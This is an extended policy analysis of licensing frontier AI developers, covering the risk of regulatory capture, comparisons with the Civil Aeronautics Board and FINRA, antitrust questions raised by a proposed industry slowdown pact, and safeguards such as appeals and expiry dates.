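Going from ten developers to four lets supervisors give each one two and a half times as much attention, but increases the error by about three-quarters. Closer inspection might make up for this where experts can judge a practice directly. It is less likely to do so where they have no absolute standard and rely on comparisons between developers, which Cotra argues is the case for loss of control.

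Yardstick competition has other weaknesses. It shows whether a developer is worse than its competitors but not whether they are all too careless. Companies can also agree to keep the standard low, which is easier for four than for thirty.

METR's estimate that Anthropic had doubled its pace shows, on a small scale, why comparing developers is both useful and difficult. The estimate relied partly on a capability index, which gave a factor of 1.9, but only 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Either the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR could not tell which from the index, but it would have had less reason to investigate without the comparison.

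A regulator can make some comparisons without licensing more developers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies gave METR access to their best internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR also tests models from outside the United States. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR made without the companies' involvement. A regulator with only three domestic licensees could likewise test foreign open-weight models for comparison. But testing a downloaded model wouldn't show how its developer guards secrets or handles incidents.

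### Inspectors who depend on the companies

Few people have the skills to inspect a frontier developer, and most of them could earn far more by working for one. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He expects that an evaluator who works in the company's offices, with the same skills as its staff but a fifth of their pay, will eventually apply for a job there and will know this while writing the reports.

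Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, finds METR too small and too close to Anthropic. METR told the press it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. It accepts no money for its assessments, but companies give it free use of their models, which Gyges considers a valuable payment. Some of its funding came through a programme financed by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic.

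The complaint about METR's size will probably become less important, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The personal ties will be harder to remove, because almost everyone who understands these systems knows people who build them. METR also needs the companies' cooperation and has acknowledged that this affected how it ran its risk assessments. A public agency with a legal right of entry would not need to stay on good terms with the companies to be let in, although it would recruit from the same small group.

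Having few developers makes it harder to restrict where inspectors can work afterwards. If the law bars inspectors from joining a company they have inspected, an inspector in a field of ten developers still has several possible employers, but one who has inspected every developer in a field of three has none. The ban must then be short, or it will put good people off the job. OpenAI's arrangements include such "cool off periods".

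Rotating inspectors, as the NRC does, is also harder when there are few developers. An inspector who moved to a different developer each year would see all three developers' secrets within three years. This would help the inspector compare them, but would also make the inspector a very attractive target for spies and recruiters. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR doesn't believe they obtained any sensitive information, but every organisation with deep access to a developer is another place from which secrets can leak.

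### Licensees too important to suspend

A licence gives a regulator power over a company only if the company believes the regulator might withdraw it. That becomes harder to believe as the number of licensees falls. Suppose N developers of equal size serve all customers, and each could take on 20 per cent more. If officials suspend one, a share 1 ÷ N of customers lose their supplier, and the remaining developers can absorb

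0.2 × (1 − 1 ÷ N)

of the whole market. With two developers, 40 per cent of all customers would have nowhere to go. With four it would be 10 per cent, and with six the others could take everyone. These figures ignore the cost of switching, which could be high for a hospital or bank that had built its systems around one model. The government might also be suspending one of its own suppliers.

Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after prosecutors charged it over the Enron affair, leaving four large accounting firms. In 2005, KPMG, one of the four, admitted wrongdoing over illegal tax shelters. Prosecutors settled with KPMG for $456 million instead of taking it to trial, and many observers thought they did so because they were afraid of reducing the four firms to three.

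The Fable 5 directive shows that officials will sometimes stop a leading developer's best product, but Anthropic's customers could still use its older models. Suspending the whole company would have been far more disruptive, and other developers might have lacked the computing power to replace it.

Officials can make their threats more believable by using smaller penalties. Bank supervisors can restrict a bank's growth without closing it, and an AI regulator could similarly stop a developer from training or using its next model while leaving its current ones on sale. Existing customers would lose nothing, but the developer would fall behind its competitors. This works only if the danger lies in the next model. Switching off a model that millions of people already depend on would still cause serious disruption, especially when there are few alternatives.

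## Whether limits on entry protect incumbents

A regulator that supervises only a few companies depends on them for information and recruits, and perhaps for its budget. The companies may come to shape the rules that apply to them and use those rules to keep competitors out. Since 2023, opponents of AI licensing have accused its supporters of wanting this. They call it regulatory capture, in which an industry deliberately steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

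### Why an industry might want regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation because it is useful to them, and win it by offering politicians votes and campaign money. Limits on entry are especially valuable because they raise prices and leave the gain with existing firms, whereas a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. Customers lose more in total than the firms gain, but each loses too little to organise against the limits.

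Stigler's theory is too broad, because governments also regulate industries that oppose regulation. Congress passed the 1962 drug law despite strong resistance from drug companies. Sam Peltzman, who had studied that law, revised the theory in 1976. In his version, politicians weigh support from an industry against support from voters and seldom give the industry everything it wants.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who worked at the Federal Trade Commission, refined this argument in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). When some American states banned alcohol sales on Sundays, Baptists supported the bans for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited because their legal competitors had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers had money to spend on keeping it. A safety rule can therefore enrich incumbents even if most of its supporters sincerely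 want safety, but incumbents' support for the rule doesn't prove that the safety concerns are wrong.

Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss thought scholars had become too quick to allege capture, so in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) they proposed a standard of proof. An accuser should say what the public interest requires, then show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this shift and did enough to cause a good part of it. A rule that happens to favour big companies doesn't meet the standard. Nor do the quicker decisions that large firms get in Carpenter's own model of drug approval, because those firms don't influence anyone to get them.

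Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the industry has made the rules worse but they still do more good than harm. They point out that industries often use their influence to weaken regulation, which Carpenter calls corrosive capture, rather than to build barriers to entry.

Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is the wrong word for AI because big business originated the rules and so had no need to capture them. Stigler would probably have agreed, since he thought most regulation began that way. But even if companies proposed a rule, it still matters whether the rule serves the public, and this is the part of Carpenter and Moss's standard that people alleging capture most often skip.

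### Forty years without a new trunk airline

The clearest historical case is the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which controlled American airlines' routes and fares. A 1938 law required airlines to have a certificate to fly passengers between states on a regular schedule. The sixteen large airlines already operating, which became known as trunk lines, got theirs almost automatically. A newcomer had to show that the "public convenience and necessity" required its service, and the existing airlines could argue at the hearing that it didn't.

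Stigler noted in 1971 that the Civil Aeronautics Board had never let in a new trunk line, and it let in none before Congress deregulated the industry in 1978. A Senate subcommittee led by Edward Kennedy counted 79 applications to enter scheduled service between 1950 and 1974, none of which the Board granted. The Board could also keep an airline out by delaying its decision. World Airways, a charter company, applied in 1967 to offer low-fare flights between the coasts. The Board left the application alone for more than six years, then dismissed it because its information was out of date.

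From the 1940s the Board did admit some smaller "local service" airlines, but it mostly kept them on short routes where they didn't threaten the trunk lines. Meanwhile, mergers reduced the number of trunk lines from sixteen to ten.

Fares within California show how much more passengers paid on regulated routes. An airline that flew only within one state didn't need the Board's permission, and Pacific Southwest Airlines competed there on price. In 1974 the 338-mile flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost about $19, according to the Kennedy inquiry, while the regulated 339-mile flight from Chicago to Minneapolis cost about $39. Good weather and heavy traffic made California cheaper to serve, but probably not by enough to explain a fare half as high.

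The airlines didn't keep all of that difference. Since they couldn't compete on fares, they competed by flying more often and serving better meals, and many of their seats were empty. Passengers therefore lost much more than the incumbents gained. AI licensees might similarly spend the profits of a protected market on chips to outdo one another, even though the policy was meant to slow a race.

It is harder to prove that the industry caused this. Airlines had lobbied for the 1938 law, and Congress openly intended the law to protect them from what it considered ruinous competition. A defender of the Board could say it did what Congress asked. But if protecting the airlines was no longer in the public interest by the 1960s, the case comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard.

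By then the Federal Aviation Administration, not the Civil Aeronautics Board, checked that airlines were safe. Congress kept those checks when it ended the Board's control of entry. New airlines soon started flying, fares fell on many routes, and the rate of fatal accidents kept declining. An AI agency could copy the aviation authority by asking only whether a developer is safe. If it also asked whether the public needed another developer, it would repeat the Board's mistake.

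### The charge against AI companies

The charge that licensing would protect incumbents spread soon after Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made an early version of it in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that malicious developers would ignore a licence, that falling costs would soon put dangerous models within reach of too many people to police, and that licensing would delay this by a few years at most. In the meantime, they warned, only a few companies could build the best models. Thousands of applications would depend on one model and share its security flaws, and a person rejected by one employer's hiring software might be rejected by every employer using the same model.

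They also described how regulatory capture could reinforce itself. Once companies hold licences, they can dismiss their critics as outsiders who don't understand the technology, which gives the companies more influence over the next set of rules.

One of their examples is out of date. They put the cost of training Falcon, then among the best open models, below $1 million. The price range they quote for its 384 chips implies $0.8 million to $2.3 million, but even the higher figure is far below the cost of a frontier run in 2026. Although matching the leaders has become more expensive, their argument concerns the cost of reaching a *fixed* capability, which has continued to fall.

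Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, replied to *Frontier AI Regulation* in July 2023 with *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. Howard argued that nobody can certify that a general-purpose model will never be used for harm, just as nobody can certify this of a computer. A regulator that tried would, in Howard's view, have to restrict access to the model itself, which would give the few companies and officials who kept access enormous power over everyone else. Howard preferred to regulate what people do with models.

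That October, Yann LeCun accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of trying to capture AI regulation. Andrew Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. Both then signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which accepted that people can misuse open models but warned that hastily passing the wrong regulation could concentrate power.

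The investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's story to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from a government-backed cartel. In interviews in late 2024, he said that Biden administration officials had met with him privately that spring and advised against funding AI start-ups, because two or three large companies would work closely with the government, which would shield them from competition.

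If officials said this, it would be the most direct evidence of a plan to limit the number of developers. But the account relies on one participant's memory of private meetings, and it conflicts with the administration's published policy. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations but did not require them to get permission. A few months after the meetings, an agency in the Commerce Department advised against restricting open weights. A few officials may have predicted or hoped for a small number of developers without the administration ever adopting that as policy.

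By 2026 most of the accusations were aimed at Anthropic. David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March and now chairs the president's council of science advisers, argues that the company uses fear to win rules that only it can easily follow. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports his prediction that models would wait in long queues for approval while China faced no such constraint. On *All In*, a podcast Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense".

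The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to letting makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generic copies. The comparison fits rules on open weights. A company that sells access to a closed model loses customers when a rival publishes something nearly as good, so a condition that no open-weight developer can meet would remove its cheapest competition. The condition would still be justified if official tests found a real danger in the open model.

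The critics have interests too:

| Party | Interest in the outcome |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Sell access to closed models and would gain from having fewer rivals |
| Jeremy Howard | Builds and teaches with models that anyone can download |
| Yann LeCun | Was chief AI scientist at Meta, which published its models' weights |
| Andrew Ng | Runs a fund that starts AI companies |
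| Mozilla | Develops open-source AI |
| Marc Andreessen | Runs a firm that invests in AI start-ups, but also in OpenAI |
| David Sacks | Co-founded a venture capital firm |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | No obvious commercial interest |

Chip makers and cloud companies also gain from open models, since whoever downloads one needs hardware to run it. In July 2026 Nvidia and Microsoft led an open letter asking the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. According to The AI Daily Brief, nearly every major technology company signed it, including OpenAI after a short delay, but Anthropic did not. This disagreement among leading developers makes a joint plan to suppress open weights less plausible, though OpenAI's signature may be weak evidence of its position, since signing a letter required little of it.

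### What the companies have lobbied for

The best-known research on capture in AI suggests that it mostly takes a different form from the one the open-source advocates fear. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how companies influence it:

| Channel of influence | Experts who raised it, of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
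| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| Status and prestige | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The experts mainly worried that this influence would leave AI with no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that put too much weight on some goals. They said much less about barriers to entry. Interviews with 17 people are evidence of what experts believe, not of how often companies succeed, and a different selection of experts might have given more weight to start-ups. Still, the most common answer suggests that a company may gain more influence by persuading officials to focus on certain risks than by asking for a particular clause. Lobbying figures don't measure that kind of persuasion.

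The companies' own lobbying fits these worries better than it fits a plan to get strict licences. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had privately argued to European officials the year before that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk under the AI Act. The company sought these lighter duties not long before Altman asked US lawmakers for a licensing requirement.

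A clearer test for companies came in 2024 with California's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of models that cost over $100 million to train to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. It would also have exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Andreessen's firm and many open-source developers. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* criticises even Anthropic for wavering. Anthropic first opposed the bill, then wrote after it was changed that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it wasn't certain of this. The governor vetoed the bill.

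The leading companies' opposition to the bill doesn't show that they have no interest in rules that shut out competitors. The bill's high threshold meant it would have done little to burden small firms, and it relied partly on lawsuits, which are most expensive for companies with a lot of money to lose. A shrewd company that wanted protection from competitors would oppose that bill and support a licence that gave some protection from lawsuits. Sacks accuses the companies of wanting this. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told them to stop demanding an approval process that replaces product liability.

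OpenAI and Anthropic each spent under $300,000 lobbying the federal government in 2023 and about $3 million in 2025. Meta, a much larger company, spent about $26 million in 2025. Lobbying disclosures show which subjects a company raised but often not which side it took.

The largest sums of campaign money have come from people who want fewer rules. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state rules on AI, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its main backers include the firm of Andreessen, a leading critic of regulatory capture, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, one of the companies Andreessen accuses of seeking it. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

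OpenAI supported licensing when it was clearly ahead and turned against prior approval once its rivals had caught up, while Anthropic asked for strict rules only after it had reached the top. This is what one would expect if each company favoured strict rules only while it was ahead.

There are also innocent explanations for the reversals. The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview gave Anthropic a real reason to change its mind, and a new president who disliked regulation gave OpenAI a political one. Two reversals are too few to show which explanation is right, but neither company's current position is, by itself, much evidence of sincerity.

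### Asking to slow down together

In September 2026 the argument turned from licences to agreements between the companies. Amodei proposed that developers coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the next day that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

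Antitrust authorities have good reason to be suspicious of agreements among AI developers to slow down. A company races partly because it would lose customers if it slowed down alone. If all its competitors slow down too, it saves money and keeps its customers. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went on research and an agreement cut research by a fifth, the company would save about $1 billion a quarter, whether its motive was safety or profit.

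In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of having agreed to delay the development of pollution controls for years. They settled without admitting it. Such a delay would have harmed the public, whereas supporters of pacing AI think a slowdown would protect it. A judge could not easily tell a harmful slowdown from a protective one without first deciding how dangerous AI is.

Courts have been reluctant to consider safety when competitors agree to limit competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to weigh the danger because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), however, the Court held that companies may lobby the government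 for a law that limits competition, even if they want it for selfish reasons. Developers can therefore lawfully ask Congress to limit the speed of AI development or require licences, but they run a legal risk if they agree on the same limit among themselves.

On 18 September four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in a federal court in California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement. They rely on the executives' public statements, treating Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. They also treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. Stan notes that the plaintiffs have no leaked documents and don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

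The plaintiffs will have trouble proving that the executives agreed to anything definite, since publicly endorsing a rival's essay doesn't commit anyone to holding back a product. They also have to show that subscribers were harmed. Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November, and it would be hard to prove that even better ones would have arrived without the talks. But a lawsuit can deter cooperation even if it fails.

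Nicholas Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter developers from joint testing and sharing information, even where these are clearly useful. In Lawfare, he suggests that Congress create a safe harbour for safety work or copy the exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Neither would need to cover an agreed slowdown, because agreeing on a release date restricts competition much more than sharing information about a new jailbreak.

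The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The article describes a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. If the companies asked for more in private than in public, their critics have a fair complaint. From the other side of politics, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and propose a way to structure safety talks until there is better leadership in Washington.

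Sacks told the companies to slow down if they wanted to, but without a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", but such an agreement could get them sued. Five days after Constantin reported his comments, the subscribers sued over an alleged agreement that was much more limited. Each company could slow down separately, but the race models explain why it might be afraid to.

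### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been planning an organisation to set safety standards. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks had begun before Amodei's essay. On 21 September, OpenAI argued for common measurements and incident reports in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*.

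Other details come from unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hope to start the group by early 2027, without government oversight. The group is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and certify outside auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

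The AI plan is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokers. FINRA has power over entry, because a firm generally has to join before it can deal with the public. But FINRA is also subject to checks that the AI plan apparently lacks. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves most of FINRA's rules, and a broker can appeal FINRA's decisions to the Commission and then to a court. Small brokers elect some of FINRA's governors.

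Without such controls, companies can use a standards body against their competitors, as the makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring did in 1980. A competitor wanted the National Fire Protection Association to allow plastic pipe in its model electrical code, which many local governments copied into law. The steel companies, which said plastic pipe was a fire hazard, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and they defeated the proposal by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) that their campaign was not immune from antitrust law.

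The AI body would begin with three founders, all of which sell closed models. A standard that required developers to be able to withdraw a model would suit all three and exclude every open-weight rival. A rival could ignore the standard if membership stayed voluntary, unless insurers or government buyers started to demand a certificate. The standard would then work like a licence that competitors issue to one another.

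### The replies

Amodei answered the charge in a post in August 2026. He rejected the assumption that all regulation concentrates power, and compared fair procedures to a court system, which can seem elitist but protects weak people better than a mob does. He says Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which Anthropic supported, sets its threshold at $500 million. Amodei also favours stricter tests for frontier models than for weaker ones.

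Exempting developers below a threshold protects most start-ups, which will never come near it, but does less for the few companies about to cross it, which are the most likely to challenge the leaders. A threshold can also discourage growth. French companies take on many extra duties at 50 employees, and Luis Garicano and colleagues found in 2016 that an unusual number stayed just below that size. A well-funded AI developer wouldn't stay small to avoid paperwork, but it might sell itself to a larger company that had already completed it.

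Karpf objects that Anthropic wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but notes that Amodei's worries haven't led Anthropic to delay its stock-market listing. A company that has already paid for a safety team loses little from a rule that requires every developer to have one. But it would be odd for a company to ask for rules it wasn't willing to follow, so Anthropic would make the same request if it were entirely sincere.

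The charge of protecting incumbents applies least to pacing. Suppose a challenger is six months behind the leaders, and a speed limit halves the leaders' rate of progress without affecting the challenger's. The challenger catches up after a year and then comes under the limit too. Such a rule would increase the number of developers at the frontier, which counts against the charge. It would also weaken one of the arguments for a limit on numbers, since more companies would be level with one another. This outcome depends on exempting the companies that are behind, which Amodei says is Anthropic's preferred version. A limit on everyone's rate of progress would preserve the leaders' advantage.

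Amodei also argues that AI concentrates power regardless of regulation, because better models need more computing power. He thinks open weights only partly solve this, since the people with the most chips still get the most out of a published model. Economists and antitrust scholars make a related argument that AI is a natural monopoly. They say that training a model is expensive but answering each question is cheap, just as a railway is expensive to build but cheap to run for each extra passenger. They add that companies with more users collect more data and so build better models. Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject the scholars' conclusion in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*.

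If they are right, supporters of licensing can't justify a barrier to entry by claiming that the market would have ended up with one or two companies anyway. Amodei's reply is strongest at the most expensive end of the market, where cost already keeps most companies out. It is weakest just below that level, where a licence might be the main obstacle.

Kahn rejects Sacks's choice between regulation and competition as a false one, and gives restaurants as an example. San Francisco regulates food safety and still has more than 3,000 of them. Kahn accepts that big chains probably find the rules easier to follow, but argues that the public is better off with them. The comparison supports a cheap licence that any competent applicant can get, which is what supporters say they want, but not one that only a few developers could afford.

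### Telling capture from sincere regulation

A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs by more, as the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in 1983. So a company's support for a rule that would cost it money is an unreliable sign of sincerity, though people often take it as one.

The Cournot example used for radio licences shows how. Two companies face a price of 100 − Q, and each unit costs them 20. If company A's cost becomes a and its rival's becomes b, A's profit is

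((100 − 2a + b) ÷ 3)²

| Effect of the rule on unit costs | A's profit | Rival's profit | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 711 | 711 | 46.7 |
| Adds 2 for both | 676 | 676 | 48.0 |
| Adds 2 for A and 10 for its rival | 822 | 427 | 50.7 |

A small, equal burden harms both companies. In the uneven case, A's costs also rise, but its profit increases by 16 per cent. In this model, A gains whenever the rule adds more than twice as much to its rival's costs as to its own. It is therefore useful to ask how a company's proposal would affect its competitors' costs, particularly those of the companies just behind it.

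A company's support for a rule would be better evidence of sincerity if the rule harmed that company more than its rivals. One example would be a rule that limited only the most capable developer's use of new models to build their successors. Support also counts for more when it continues after legislators add fines and deadlines to a bill. OpenAI did not meet this second standard on SB 1047, and Anthropic met it only partly.

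Private requests are more informative than public ones. If Congress published the amendments each company privately proposed, outsiders could see whether Anthropic wanted a wider exemption for small firms and whether OpenAI wanted protection from lawsuits. Share prices could also provide evidence. If a leading developer's shares rose whenever a licensing bill advanced, that would suggest investors expected the law to protect it. This test is of little use for now, because the listed companies, such as Google, have many other businesses that affect their share prices.

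Once a licensing system existed, its records would be the best evidence of whether it protected incumbents. Officials could publish how many newcomers applied, how long each waited and why any were refused. The 79 failed applications were convincing evidence against the Civil Aeronautics Board because they were so easy to understand. AI would have far fewer applicants. If three newcomers applied in ten years and all were refused, the officials might have been unfair or the applicants might have been unsafe, and someone independent would need to read the files to find out which.

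None of these tests would show whether a licence is worthwhile, because a rule's merits don't depend on the motives of the people who write it or the companies that want it. Applying Carpenter and Moss's standard still requires a view of how much danger AI poses, which is what Sacks and Amodei really disagree about. In September, Sacks said of the fears that "this is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Someone who agrees with him will see almost any costly safety rule as protection for incumbents.

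### Safeguards

The most useful safeguard is a law that requires officials to grant a licence to every developer that meets published safety conditions, so that they have no reason to consider whether the market needs another one. Many American states still apply that test to hospitals through certificate-of-need laws, which often let existing hospitals object to a new one. An AI law could let competitors submit evidence of danger but require officials to disregard any complaint about lost business.

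Published conditions can still be unfair. Companies that already meet a condition may have helped to write it, and a requirement to use a particular method of securing model weights could exclude a newcomer with an equally good one. Conditions that specify a result, such as resisting a certain kind of theft, avoid excluding that newcomer if officials can measure the result. Officials often can't measure results for the risk of losing control of a model, so some discretion will remain.

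How a regulator is funded matters more when there are few licensees. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated American savings banks, was funded by fees from the banks it supervised. A Senate investigation found that Washington Mutual provided 12 to 15 per cent of the agency's revenue, and the agency went easy on the bank before it collapsed in 2008. If an AI regulator were funded the same way by four equal licensees, each would provide a quarter of its revenue. Congress could set the fees by law and send them to the Treasury, so that the regulator's budget didn't depend on keeping any one company. The companies would have a reason to lobby Congress about the budget, but they would have to do it in public. There must also be no second regulator for the companies to switch to, as there was for savings banks.

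The risk of capture also depends on who employs the assessors. OpenAI's blueprint assumes that a private industry will emerge to assess the developers. Khan points out that with roughly five leading developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building that industry from nothing. This is one of the few ways a small field makes capture easier to resist. Wei and colleagues also recommend building expertise inside government and finding funding for AI research from outside the companies.

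A rejected applicant needs to be able to appeal to someone outside the agency, with a short deadline for the decision. An airline could perhaps wait six years, but an AI start-up would run out of money or fall too far behind to catch up. If the agency does not respond to an application, the applicant should be able to appeal, but the licence should not be granted automatically, since an overworked agency might then let a dangerous model through. However, rich companies can afford more appeals, and if incumbents could appeal against a newcomer's licence, they could use the courts to delay the newcomer.

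Expiry dates force legislators to reconsider rules that may no longer be useful. In 1978 Congress set dates for the Civil Aeronautics Board to lose its control of routes and then of fares, and the agency closed at the end of 1984. But expiry dates have often failed when a licensed group wants to keep its protection. Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found in 2015 that American states had removed licensing from an occupation only eight times in about 40 years, even though many states required regular reviews.

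An expiry date on an entire AI law would be risky, because a deadlocked Congress could let the safety rules lapse during a dangerous period. Legislators could instead put an expiry date only on the provisions that limit entry. A cap on the number of developers, or a condition that only closed developers can meet, would end after three years unless Congress voted to renew it, while the duties to test models and protect their weights would continue. Incumbents would then have to defend the limit in public every three years against newcomers who could show how it had harmed them.
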